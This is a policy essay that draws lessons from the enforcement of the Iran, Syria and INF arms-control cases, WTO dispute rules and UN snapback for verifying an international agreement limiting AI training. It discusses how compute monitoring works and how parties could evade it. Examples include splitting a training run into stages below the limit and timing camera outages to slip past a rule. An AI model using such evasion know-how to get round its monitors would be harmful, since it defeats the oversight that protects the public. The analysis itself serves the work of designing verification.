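On 14 August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed two undeclared nuclear sites, at Natanz and Arak. ElBaradei, by then Director General, asked to visit, and Iran agreed to let him come in October. He got there in late February 2003, after what he called "a long list of excuses", and Iran admitted that Natanz was a uranium enrichment plant.

The US wanted the board to send the case to the Security Council that June. Britain, France and Germany negotiated instead. In October 2003 Iran promised them that it would suspend enrichment and follow an Additional Protocol, an agreement that lets IAEA inspectors look beyond declared sites. The deal broke down in 2004, when Iran resumed making centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. A second deal that November lasted until the following summer, when Mahmoud Ahmadinejad became president and Iran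 restarted uranium conversion, the step before enrichment.

The board found Iran in non-compliance on 24 September 2005. Its resolution (IAEA 2005) based the finding on violations "detailed in" the Director General's report of November 2003. The board had therefore known the facts behind its finding for 22 months, which it spent on diplomacy rather than on collecting evidence.

Even after finding that Iran had breached its safeguards obligations, the IAEA board set no date for referring it to the Security Council, as Kerr noted in *IAEA Cites Iran on Safeguards Failures*. Russia offered to enrich uranium for Iran on Russian soil, but Iran refused and broke the agency's seals at Natanz in January 2006. On 4 February the board told the Director General to send the file to the Security Council, which ElBaradei (2006) did. In July the Council gave Iran a month to suspend enrichment, and in December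 it imposed sanctions.

#### What did the wait achieve?

Support for enforcement against Iran grew between September 2005 and December 2006. The IAEA board's September finding of noncompliance passed by 22 votes to one, with 12 abstentions, including Russia and China. Both voted in February to refer Iran to the Security Council, and that resolution passed by 27 to three with five abstentions. Their support mattered more than the change in the vote count because either could have vetoed sanctions. The Council adopted sanctions unanimously in December.

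The talks also gave inspectors better access. Iran applied the Additional Protocol voluntarily from December 2003 to February 2006, according to the IAEA (2025), and Findlay credits the protocol with revealing much of what the agency learned. Iran stopped applying it as soon as the board voted for referral. ElBaradei had feared that Iran would leave the NPT, as North Korea had just done, but Iran stayed and ordinary inspections continued for years.

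But Iran used the time as well. Its chief negotiator, Hassan Rouhani, later said in a speech that Iran had completed its uranium conversion plant at Isfahan while talking to the Europeans. Iran also razed a site at Lavisan, in Tehran, where inspectors suspected weapons research.

Imposing the first, fairly mild sanctions on Iran in 2003, three years earlier than they began, might not have done much to stop its nuclear programme. Iran had a few hundred centrifuges at Natanz when the sanctions began and about 19,000 at its enrichment plants by 2013. It accepted strict limits only in 2015, after much harsher sanctions and two years of negotiation. Still, Iran had far less to give up in 2003, and American troops had just overthrown the government of neighbouring Iraq. US intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted its weapons design work in autumn 2003 because of international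 pressure, which suggests that the threat of referral was doing some good during the talks.

### Iran again: the finding and the bombs

The US left the 2015 agreement in 2018, and Iran again stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021. By then inspectors had found uranium particles at several places that Iran had never declared. Iran's explanations did not satisfy them, and between June 2020 and November 2024 the board passed five resolutions calling on Iran to cooperate.

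On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in non-compliance for the second time. The resolution, in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), again put off the referral, leaving the board to address its "timing and content" later. Australia's Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna argued that Iran had had plenty of time and that inaction would damage the board's authority. DW reported that Iran announced a new enrichment site and better centrifuges at its Fordow plant.

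Israel began striking Iranian nuclear sites the next day. The US joined the strikes, which continued until 24 June, so nobody can tell how Iran would have responded to the finding alone.

Inspectors have had varying access since then, but they have not returned to the bombed sites. In September 2025 Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on how inspections would resume (World Nuclear News, *Iran, IAEA agree to resume cooperation*). The IAEA (2025) told its board that by 19 November inspectors had visited many of the facilities that the attacks had not hit. The following day the board passed a resolution demanding more information about Iran's enriched uranium, and Iran responded by formally cancelling the Cairo agreement (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*).

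A new war began on 28 February 2026, with further strikes on nuclear facilities. On 10 June, a year after the finding, the board complained that Iran had still not remedied its violations. But it said only that it was ready to address the timing of a report to the Security Council, according to its resolution in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Two weeks later, Director General Rafael Grossi said inspections would go ahead under an interim deal between the US and Iran, but Iran said they would have to wait for a final deal, Associated Press reported in *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026).

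International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors had not reached Iran's bombed sites by 19 November 2026. The only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant, Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. The US, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV.

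The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three Iranian enrichment plants known to be running, but because of them, nobody outside Iran knows where its highly enriched uranium is. Before the attack, inspectors could check the stockpile, which included about 440 kg of material close to weapons grade. The agency's 2005 goal was to detect the loss of such material within one month, but by November it had been unable to check the stockpile for 17 months.

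The board passed five resolutions with no penalty attached, and a supporter of early pressure could reasonably say that it should have acted in 2020 or 2021, when the stockpile was much smaller. However, the cancellation of the Cairo agreement suggests that pressure can also lead to a loss of access, at least when the state has recently been bombed and has little left to gain by cooperating.

### Syria: a case about a building that was gone

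In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. The US had already concluded that it was a nuclear reactor, but did not tell the IAEA until April 2008. By the time inspectors visited on 23 June, Syria had cleared the ruins and put up a new building. Syria said the old one had been a non-nuclear military installation.

The inspectors' samples contained particles of processed uranium, which Syria blamed on Israeli bombs. Syria refused a second visit. For nearly three years the agency wrote reports, analysed satellite images and asked questions. In May 2011 it concluded that the building was "very likely a nuclear reactor" that Syria should have declared, and on 9 June the board found Syria in non-compliance. The vote was 17 to six with 11 abstentions, the most divided in any such case, according to Findlay.

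The finding came three years and nine months after the bombing and led to no UN penalty. Russia argued that a reactor that no longer existed could not threaten international peace. By then civil war had broken out in Syria, and the site later fell to the Islamic State group.

The agency could have demanded a special inspection in 2008. Olli Heinonen, who ran its inspections, supported the idea, but ElBaradei said there was no clear legal basis for it. Findlay finds that view odd given the evidence. Bruno Pellaud, an earlier head of inspections, thought that if Syria had refused, the later referral would have been much stronger. But several Western governments hoped to draw Syria away from Iran, and a British adviser told ElBaradei's successor that he could not "slay too many dragons at once". A confrontation might also have ended inspectors' access to a small research reactor in Damascus,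 which Syria still allowed.

The case for pressing harder is stronger in Syria than in Iran. Syria had closed the main site to inspectors after a single day, so the agency had little access left to lose, and waiting gave Syria more time to remove evidence. But waiting did little harm to other countries, because the bombing had already stopped the violation. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities promised the inspectors access. They have no reason to protect the old government, so the inspectors may eventually get better answers.

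### The missile that Russia said did not fly too far

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet (later Russian) ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Inspections ended in 2001, after the two sides had destroyed their existing missiles. The treaty had no independent body to rule on violations, so each government had to judge the other's compliance from intelligence.

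The US first raised its concerns with Russia in 2013. Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, later described the alleged violation. Russia tested a cruise missile, the 9M729, from a fixed launcher to distances well over 500 kilometres, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. It then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres. Each test might have looked legal by itself, but together they allowed Russia to develop a missile that the treaty banned.

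The two governments' dispute then went through these steps:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2014 | The US publicly accuses Russia of violating the treaty |
| 2015 | Russia completes its flight tests, according to Coats |
| November 2016 | The treaty's joint commission meets for the first time in 13 years |
| Early 2017 | US officials say Russia has begun deploying the missile |
| December 2017 | The US restricts trade with two Russian companies involved |
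| 20 October 2018 | President Trump says the US will leave the treaty |
| 4 December 2018 | The US gives Russia 60 days to return to compliance |
| 23 January 2019 | Russia displays a launcher and missile container, and says the range is 480 kilometres |
| 2 February 2019 | The US suspends the treaty and gives six months' notice of withdrawal |
| 2 August 2019 | The US withdrawal takes effect |

American officials raised the matter with Russia at least 30 times in those years. Russia denied violating the treaty and made its own accusations, including that American missile defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. The US did not send anyone to the January display because looking at a missile on the ground does not show how far it can fly.

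The dates support the complaint that the US was too slow. Russia finished testing and began deployment before the US imposed any economic penalty over the missile, and had deployed several battalions by late 2018. An earlier penalty, perhaps in 2014, would have come before deployment. But it is doubtful that this would have worked, because Russia was already under sanctions for seizing Crimea and had not changed course there.

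Waiting did win the US support from its allies. The US shared only limited intelligence at first, and some European governments were unconvinced. But on the day of the ultimatum, all the NATO foreign ministers declared that Russia had violated the treaty. Leaving the treaty in 2014 would probably have divided the alliance and freed Russia to deploy openly. The US was putting the treaty itself at risk, since inspectors had no access to lose.

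The ultimatum was a weak test of whether pressure works. Trump had announced six weeks earlier that the US would leave the treaty, so Russia had reason to doubt that complying would save it. Withdrawal was also what Iklé called a restorative response, since it only restored the US's right to build the missiles the treaty banned. The US tested one 16 days after leaving, and Russia kept its own.

### What differs for AI

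The governments in these cases could usually wait because nuclear and missile programmes are slow. North Korea took more than 13 years to get from the first finding to a test. The North Korean finding was the fastest of the five, but it still came ten months after inspectors first arrived. In that time, 10,000 H100s could train the 400-billion-parameter model almost three times. Waiting for Russia and China to support a referral, as the Europeans did over Iran, might still make sense for a slow build-up of undeclared chips, but if a training run were already under way, their support would probably arrive after the model was finished.

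AI cases would also involve private developers far more often. The programmes in North Korea, Iran, Syria and Russia belonged to the state, even where a company nominally ran them. The nearest exception is the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Pakistan's government said it had not authorised the sales. It pardoned Khan in 2004 and never let foreign investigators question him. A government's claim that it did not know what an AI company was doing could more easily be true, but the other parties would still need access to the company's staff and records to check it.

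The most difficult difference between the nuclear cases and AI is in the evidence. Plutonium samples contradicted North Korea's account, and uranium particles survived Syria's demolition work and Iran's clean-ups, in some cases for more than 15 years. Governments had also agreed that undeclared uranium was a matter for the IAEA. A training run leaves no comparable residue on a chip, and the parties to an AI agreement have not yet agreed on what would count as a sign that a run took place.

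A limit on training compute resembles the 500-kilometre limit on missiles. Inspectors can see the chips but not what has been run on them, just as Russia's visitors could see the launcher but not how far the missile could fly. A state could also split a training run into stages that each stay below the limit, much as Russia allegedly split its tests. Negotiators would therefore have to agree in advance which stages count together and which records a chip owner must keep.

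Under Article 19 of the standard IAEA inspection agreement, the IAEA's board can act when the agency is "not able to verify" that a state has not diverted nuclear material, even without proof of diversion. The board relied on this article in June 2025, alongside its finding of non-compliance. An AI treaty could let its council act the same way when a data centre's logs are missing or the owner refuses inspectors. The first response should be easy to reverse, such as pausing the disputed cluster until inspectors have the evidence they need.

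## Who decides that talks have failed, and can the step be automatic?

On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council, 15 months after finding it in non-compliance. It was the board's first referral of Iran in 20 years, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). According to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026), the resolution passed by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions, and Iran called it "fundamentally irrelevant".

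Eight days later the Security Council voted on whether a panel of experts should keep monitoring the UN sanctions on Iran. Eleven members voted for the panel and two against, but the proposal failed because the two were Russia and China, which have vetoes, according to Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). The proposal before the IAEA's board also had a large majority, and it passed because no government has a veto there.

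### Who can block the next step?

A voting rule determines who can block a case and what happens if the members can't agree. The IAEA's board can make a finding or a referral if more members vote for it than against it. The Security Council can impose sanctions only with nine of its 15 votes and no veto from the US, Russia, China, Britain or France.

| Step | What it takes to stop it | If nobody decides | Can the accused stop it alone? |
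|---|---|---|---|
| Finding or referral by the IAEA's board | As many votes against as for | No finding | No |
| Sanctions by the Security Council | One veto, or seven members withholding their votes | No sanctions | Only a permanent member |
| WTO ruling, as designed | All members voting to reject it | The ruling takes effect | No |
| WTO ruling since December 2019 | An appeal by the loser | The ruling takes effect if nobody appeals | Yes |
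| Challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention | Three-quarters of the Executive Council, within 12 hours | The inspection goes ahead | No |
| Return of UN sanctions on Iran | Nine votes and no veto, within 30 days | The sanctions return | No |
| Challenge inspection in the MIRI draft | One member of the Executive Council | No inspection | Only a Council member, at first the US or China |

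If the members disagree, an ordinary vote leaves everything as it is, which suits a violator. Under several of the rules in the table, the case instead moves forward unless enough members agree to stop it.

### The WTO turned consensus around

Under the GATT, a trade ruling took effect only if every member agreed, so the losing government could block it. The WTO reversed the rule in 1995. A ruling now takes effect unless every member, including the government that won, votes to reject it, which has never happened.

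Deadlines keep a case moving. If 60 days of consultations produce no settlement, the complaining government can ask for a panel. The accused government can block the request at one meeting but not at the next. The panel should report within six months, or nine at most, and the members have 60 days to adopt the report. An appeal should take no more than 90 days. The loser then gets a reasonable time to comply, usually up to 15 months. If it hasn't complied by then, the members must authorise retaliation within 30 days unless all of them object.

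A case that used all this time would take about two and a half years, and panels often run late. An AI agreement would need far shorter limits, but it could copy the principle that a case goes ahead when the members disagree.

The members still needed consensus to appoint appeal judges, which allowed the United States to block new appointments. It complained that the judges exceeded their powers and missed their 90-day limit, and it kept blocking until, in December 2019, there were fewer than the three judges needed to hear a case. A ruling under appeal can't take effect, so a losing government can now stall indefinitely by appealing to a body with no judges. Indonesia did this in December 2022, after losing to the EU in a case over its ban on nickel ore exports.

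Other members have partly worked around this. The EU, China and others agreed in 2020 to have arbitrators hear appeals in disputes among themselves. In 2021 the EU also passed a law that lets it retaliate when an opponent blocks a case this way.

### How snapback worked

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran applied the same idea to sanctions through "snapback", in which suspended sanctions return unless a body votes to keep them suspended. *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (United Nations, 2015) contains the full text of the resolution that created snapback.

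Any state in the deal could notify the Security Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If no member had proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to. Unless the Council adopted the resolution, six earlier sanctions resolutions applied again from midnight Greenwich time after the thirtieth day, so a president who refused to hold the vote could not have prevented the sanctions on Iran from returning.

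The US, Britain or France could veto the resolution to continue sanctions relief, so the veto helped the states accusing Iran rather than those supporting it. The state that had sent the notice could also stop the process by telling the Security Council that the issue had been resolved.

Russia and China accepted all this in 2015, when the Council unanimously adopted resolution 2231. But the arrangement was set to expire on 18 October 2025, and the Council said the deal should not set a precedent for any other state.

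### Thirty days in 2025

Britain, France and Germany sent the notice on 28 August 2025. According to Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the “Snapback” of UN Sanctions* (2025), they cited a uranium stockpile more than 40 times the deal's limit. They had already offered to postpone the October expiry if Iran restored inspectors' access, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the US. They complained that Iran had not engaged with the offer, but said they would keep talking during the 30 days.

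On 10 September the IAEA announced an agreement reached in Cairo with Iran on resuming inspections. The agreement set no deadlines for Iran, and nobody could have checked its implementation before the 30 days ran out. It apparently did not satisfy the Europeans.

South Korea, which held the Council's presidency, put the required resolution to a vote on 19 September. It got four of the nine votes it needed, as Mishra (2025) reported in *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*. A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month delay. An early Russian version would also have barred the Council from considering the matter during the delay, which would have prevented the Europeans from using snapback. Russia and China dropped that clause before the vote, but Western members still objected that the proposal required nothing of Iran, and it also got four votes. The sanctions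 were due to return at 8 p.m. New York time on 27 September, according to Reuters' *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails* (2025).

The Europeans handled the deadline well in one respect, by naming in advance what would earn an extension. Their threat may also have helped produce the Cairo agreement, which came 13 days after the notice. But snapback was all or nothing, so the Europeans could not respond to Iran's partial step by restoring only some of the sanctions. Iran then moved to suspend its cooperation with inspectors, as the title of Arms Control Today's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* indicates.

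### Did the sanctions really come back?

Russia, China and Iran called the notice "null and void". They argued that the Europeans had kept some of their own sanctions on Iran, had sided with the US after it left the deal, and had not first gone through the deal's dispute procedure. Britain's ambassador replied that a notice from a participant was "all that is required", as Mishra reported.

The resolution's wording favours Britain. It only "encourages" the participants to use the dispute procedure, and the notifying state need only believe that there has been a serious violation. The argument about Europe's own conduct is harder to dismiss, because the International Court of Justice held in 1971 that a state that doesn't fulfil its own obligations can't keep the rights it claims from the same relationship. No court has ruled on whether that principle applies here.

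An earlier attempt had failed over a similar argument. In August 2020, two years after leaving the deal, the United States tried to trigger snapback, claiming it still had the right because the resolution listed it as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members disagreed, including Britain, France and Germany. The United States announced that the sanctions had returned, but most governments carried on as before. Even a penalty designed to be automatic can depend on whether other states accept that the accuser had the right to trigger it.

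Russia has since argued that resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, so the Council no longer has an Iranian nuclear issue to discuss (Anadolu Agency, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*, 2026). This argument depends on the first, because paragraph 9 of the resolution cancels the expiry if the old sanctions have returned.

Russia and China could not veto the return of the sanctions, but they could obstruct the expert panel meant to monitor them. The UN Secretary-General proposed members for the panel, but the Security Council never approved them. The panel's mandate ran out after the vetoes of September 2026, although the sanctions remain in force, according to Associated Press. The United States had disabled the WTO's appeals process in a similar way, by blocking appointments instead of rulings. Negotiators who want an automatic step should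 therefore also agree on who appoints the people it depends on, and let those people stay in office until someone replaces them.

### Goldschmidt's standing resolution

Snapback covered a single country, but Pierre Goldschmidt, the former head of IAEA inspections, wanted a mechanism that would apply to any state. In January 2006, a few weeks before the board first referred Iran, he called for the Security Council to adopt a general resolution in advance that would "automatically authorize three steps" after any finding of non-compliance (Carnegie Endowment, 2006). Inspectors would get wider powers until they had resolved their doubts. The state would have to suspend its most sensitive nuclear work, such as enriching uranium. It also could no longer hope to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty and keep what it had gained by cheating.

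The three steps are mild compared with a trade embargo. They mostly aim to establish what happened and stop the situation from getting worse, so a mistaken finding would do limited harm. The Council would also agree on them before it knew which country they would affect, so no member would be trying to protect an ally.

Goldschmidt's *IAEA Safeguards* sets out the steps the Security Council would take against any violator, and he was still calling for automatic sanctions in *Looking beyond Iran and North Korea* (2011). New Paradigms Forum's *The Promise and Problems of Security Council “Automaticity”* describes him as the idea's most diligent champion. A Carnegie Endowment analysis (2018) called it "disturbing" that governments had not adopted measures comparable to earlier reforms after the crises over Iran and North Korea in 2003.

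The Council has not adopted the resolution, and the reasons are partly inferred. It has the power to do so, since it passed general binding rules on terrorist financing in 2001 and on keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists in 2004. But Goldschmidt's resolution would target governments rather than terrorists. The permanent members would give up the chance to shield a partner, as Russia did for Syria, or to trade their vote for something else. Countries with enrichment plants would accept a risk for no obvious benefit, whereas Iran accepted snapback because it got sanctions relief in exchange.

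The proposal might also make findings of non-compliance rarer. Governments on the IAEA's board already hesitate to make them because a referral should follow. If a finding also shut down enrichment plants, some governments would probably hesitate longer, and the political bargaining would move from the Council to the board. An AI treaty could have the same problem if a finding set off heavy penalties. The problem would be less severe if the trigger were a plain fact, such as a locked door, that needed no finding.

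### In the MIRI draft, the US and China can each say no

A challenge inspection under the MIRI draft needs the Executive Council's consensus, so the Council's first members, the US and China, could each block an inspection of their own sites. Adding members would make this worse, since each new one would also get a veto.

Article III of the draft requires consensus for all "proactive" Council decisions but does not define the term. The next sentence provides that without consensus "the proposed changes are not adopted", which might suggest that the rule was written for policy changes. But the draft gives the Council no other voting rule, so a finding and the penalties that follow it probably need consensus too. If so, the US or China could block a case against itself at the inspection, the finding or the penalty.

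Declared training runs have the opposite default. A medium-sized run, between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, so one objection can stop a company that openly declares its run. But if an American or Chinese project is suspected of hiding a huge run, its own government can veto action against it.

The veto does less damage than it seems to, because the draft expects the US and China to check on each other independently. The technical body must pass all its information to both of them, so either could reach its own conclusion without a vote. But neither could get access to a suspected secret site without one. The draft also allows a party to take Protective Actions on credible evidence without asking the Council first. The Council reviews such an action afterwards, but a ruling against the US or China would presumably need that country's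 own vote. So a government would need the accused country's consent to inspect a data centre but not to sabotage it, and the reverse would be safer.

### Taking the accused out of the vote

The simplest fix is to stop the suspected state from voting on its own case. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, neither the accuser nor the accused may take part when the Executive Council decides whether to stop a challenge inspection. The UN Charter also requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Security Council votes on recommending a peaceful settlement. Members have rarely followed this rule, and it does not apply to votes on sanctions.

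With only two members, excluding the accused would leave the accuser to decide alone, and excluding both would leave nobody to decide. The draft's version with a 15-member council would work better, since 13 members would remain after excluding both, and seven would make a majority. A suspected state could still try to disqualify its accuser on other matters by filing a counter-complaint. Exclusion should therefore apply only to the case in question, and a new complaint should not delay an older one.

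The great powers might accept this, since the US and China already did when they joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. But the American law implementing the convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. The US might want a similar exception for military data centres, where a hidden training run would be most worrying.

### Letting inspectors start the clock

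Another option is to let a technical body start a deadline without a vote. In a small example from the MIRI draft, the Director-General can immediately change the training thresholds, the size of clusters that need monitoring or the boundaries of restricted research if delay would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

Drafters could extend this to suspected violations. The Director-General might certify that a state had refused access for 24 hours or had disconnected a camera. The certificate would trigger an inspection and set a date for the Council to vote on a finding, perhaps a week later. The Director-General would only have to report what inspectors had seen, and would not have to accuse anyone of secret training.

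The officials would need some protection from the governments they reported on. Under the draft, the Council appoints the Director-General for four years, renewable once, and can recall them. If recall requires consensus, no single government could dismiss the Director-General over a certificate it disliked. But it could block a second term, so a Director-General who wanted one would have a reason to avoid displeasing the US or China. A single longer term would remove that reason. The draft also gives each Council member a veto over the technical body's decisions, and that veto would have to exclude these certificates.

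Negotiators could also agree on the consequences in advance. An undisputed breach, such as a chip register that is two weeks overdue, could automatically suspend the state's next delivery of chips until it files the register. An automatic penalty would not work for a dispute over whether two training stages count as one run, because somebody has to judge that first. A fixed list of breaches also encourages states to stop just short of them. If the list included camera outages of 24 hours, a government might learn to reconnect each camera after 23, so the list would also need to cover repeated short outages.

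### Chips that stop unless somebody renews them

The MIRI draft allows for devices that let the Council switch off chips if it can't verify compliance. Switching them off would probably take consensus, so the US or China could block the decision and keep its own chips running. With the locks that Scher and colleagues left out of the draft, chips need regular approval from several countries to keep running, so a disagreement stops them.

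The expiring chip licences that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose have the same advantage. A government can decline to sign the next licence instead of having to take a hostile step against a suspected state.

The number of signatures then matters a lot. As an example with invented numbers, suppose five authorities decide independently on each renewal. Each wrongly refuses a compliant state 5% of the time and correctly refuses a violator 80% of the time.

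| Signatures needed | A compliant state loses its licence | A violator gets its licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | Almost never | 67% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 6% |
| 5 of 5 | 23% | 0.03% |

A compliant state with monthly licences has a 95% chance of at least one wrongful shutdown in a year if all five authorities must sign, and about a 1.4% chance if three are enough. A middle rule is clearly the best of these, but real authorities would not decide independently. Three close allies could shut down a rival's chips or keep a friend's running, so the authorities would have to come from different camps.

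Countries would fear depending on even a fair licensing board, because it would let foreigners shut down any hospitals, banks or military systems that run on licensed chips. Refusing a licence during a crisis could look like an attack. Licences that only limited training, by slowing the connections between chips, might be easier to accept.

Licensing would also take years to become useful, because the locks would be built into new chips and the millions already in use would keep running without permission. Scher and colleagues note that AI chips usually last only a few years, so the number of chips without locks would fall as owners replaced them, provided nobody had hoarded old ones. Until engineers can build locks that a government's own experts can't break, a missing signature would mainly stop honest users.

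### How much should happen automatically?

An automatic step takes effect before anyone can consider an innocent explanation, so automation is best suited to steps that do little harm when they are wrong. A needless inspection wastes some money and reveals some confidential information, but a needless trade embargo could destroy the agreement. In the earlier example, where an anomaly raised the probability of a violation to 32%, it would be reasonable to trigger an inspection automatically, but not sanctions.

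If one government's word is enough to start an inspection, a state could also make an accusation it knows is false to spy on a rival or interrupt its business. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows its Council to stop a frivolous or abusive request, and the MIRI draft's cap of 20 inspections a year would limit the damage. A state that repeatedly sent inspectors to empty buildings could also lose the right to trigger an inspection alone.

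States' reluctance to sign is probably the greatest obstacle to an automatic step. Governments have accepted such steps when they got something in return, as Iran did, or when they expected to win as often as they lost, as in trade. Even then, the United States disabled the WTO's appeals process when it disliked the results. A great power that can't block a ruling it strongly opposes may leave the agreement or keep it understaffed, so removing every veto could weaken the agreement.

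A more realistic bargain would let the US and China keep their vetoes over sanctions, but not over inspections or the date of a vote. Either could still block sanctions against itself, but it would have to do so publicly and by a fixed date, after the other parties had received the inspectors' report. Those parties could then decide whether to impose their own penalties.

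## What may be done before the procedure has finished?

While a case waits for an inspection or a vote, the other parties can keep talking to the suspected state and also limit what it does. The United States did both in 1978, when it set a date for stopping Air France's flights and pressed for arbitration. The most useful interim steps reduce the harm from a possible violation without assuming that there has been one.

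An appendix to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists five responses to unclear evidence, from the mildest to the most severe.

| Response | What it can settle | Main cost | How a party could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | Honest mistakes, and legal activity that looks odd | A few days | The suspected state stalls |
| Focused investigation | Whether an anomaly at one site is real | Inspectors' time and disruption at the site | A rival keeps asking for one to disrupt a business |
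| More intrusive verification | What the chips were doing | Loss of confidentiality | Inspectors copy commercial or military secrets |
| Precautionary pause | Whether a violation is continuing on declared chips | Lost computing time | A rival holds back a competitor |
| Partial penalty | Nothing about the facts, but it makes repeated small violations less profitable | Harm to innocent states | Accusers raise doubts instead of looking for proof |

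### Questions, closer checks and open code

Questions cause less offence when governments have a regular place to ask them. The US and the Soviet Union set up a standing commission for this in 1972. The Soviet Union complained there that the shelters protecting American missile silos from the weather during construction also hid the silos from satellites. The US eventually made the shelters smaller, without either government having to prove or admit bad faith.

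In a focused investigation, inspectors check more of the chips, staff or computing jobs at the suspicious site. Suppose 1% of a data centre's jobs are forbidden and inspectors always recognise one when they check it. A random sample of 50 jobs would include a forbidden one about 40% of the time, and a sample of 300 about 95% of the time. The extra checks are a burden on the owner, which gives it a reason to keep accurate records.

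More intrusive verification gives inspectors more information from each check. Under the system that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes, an automated test would normally report only whether a job complied. Inspectors could ask for a longer answer, though even a few kilobytes might leak an algorithm. They could then let more people examine the declarations, starting with the suspected state's own employees, and eventually read the code themselves. A short pause may do less lasting damage than intrusive verification, although the pause comes later on the list, because a state can restart its chips but cannot erase what foreign inspectors have learned from its code.

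Partial penalties are meant for a state that commits many small violations, each hard to prove. Suppose a violation is worth 1 unit to the state and the penalty for a proven one is 3. If the parties act only when they are nearly certain, a state whose violations never look more than 50% likely is never penalised. If they impose half the penalty at 50%, the state loses 1.5 for each violation, which is more than it gains. But half the states in that position are innocent, and they lose 1.5 too. The parties should therefore choose a penalty they can reverse, such as delaying a chip delivery. The appendix also suggests imposing the penalty with some probability, but a government would struggle to explain why it had penalised another at random.

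### Switching off the suspicious cluster

A precautionary pause means turning off some or all of a state's computing clusters during an investigation. It shows that no violation is continuing on those chips, but it has no effect on a hidden cluster. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reserves it for extreme cases because of the economic cost.

That cost depends mostly on how many chips the pause covers. At a rental price of $2 an hour for each H100, a ten-day pause costs $4.8 million for a cluster of 10,000 chips and $48 million for one of 100,000. Pausing one suspicious cluster is a modest interim measure, because an innocent developer can restart its training run from the last saved copy and mainly loses time. Pausing a whole country's chips is a severe penalty. A country that had to turn off five million chips would lose $2.4 billion, and its hospitals and banks might lose services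 they depend on.

The earlier example of 140 suspicious cases can show when a pause is worthwhile. A wrongful penalty counted as 1 unit of harm and an unpenalised violation as 4, and inspectors would catch 36 of the 45 violators. If a quarter of those 36 completed their violations before the inspectors reported, waiting would add 36 units of harm, 4 for each of the nine violations. A pause would prevent this, but it would also apply to the 95 innocent states. It is worthwhile if it harms each of them less than about 38% as much as a wrongful penalty would.

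The International Court of Justice can issue similar orders, called interim measures, without first deciding whether anyone has broken the law, if a claim is plausible and the other side could do irreparable damage before the judgment. In March 1999 Germany asked the court to stop Arizona from executing a German citizen, Walter LaGrand. Within about a day, the court ordered the US to take all measures at its disposal to prevent the execution, but Arizona executed him that same day. Two years later the court ruled that its interim orders are binding. An international body can evidently act within a day, but somebody still has to carry out the order. If inspectors are already inside a data centre, they can at least see whether its owner has obeyed an order to turn off the chips.

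A party might also seek a pause to slow a rival. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests requiring several parties to approve enforcement, which would make this harder. An expiry date would help too, because the accusers would need new evidence to extend the pause.

### Chips that nobody can check

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the MIRI draft, requires some shutdowns even when nobody suspects a violation. Under Article VII, the owner must power off AI hardware if the technical body decides that current methods cannot give enough assurance about how it is used. Inspectors or another approved method must then confirm that it stays off. Article VI similarly stops AI chip production at any factory where tracking isn't feasible.

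Like expiring chip licences, these rules leave the owner worse off until doubts are resolved, which gives the owner a reason to help the inspectors. It is also much easier to check that a cluster is drawing no power than to work out what it is computing.

An honest owner may lose the use of its chips only because verification technology is not good enough. Scher and colleagues think that current remote monitoring probably has security flaws that owners could exploit, so chips would need continuous on-site inspection or would have to stay off until the technology improved. Military data centres would be especially difficult because the draft gives inspectors less physical access to them. This may make it harder to provide enough assurance, but the US and China could each veto an order to shut down their own. Slowing the connections between chips would often be a better first step than shutting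 the chips down.

Article IV contains two more ways to stop a run before any finding. The technical body can pause an approved training run if the model shows worrying abilities or behaviour. A government that discovers a run above the limits on its own territory must report and halt it, and needs the technical body's approval to resume it. The second rule could help a government that really did not know what a company was doing, since it gives that government something specific to do as soon as it finds out.

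### What does a pause buy?

A long pause can gain very little time if most of the work continues. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no particular incident had prompted the decision. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the delay.

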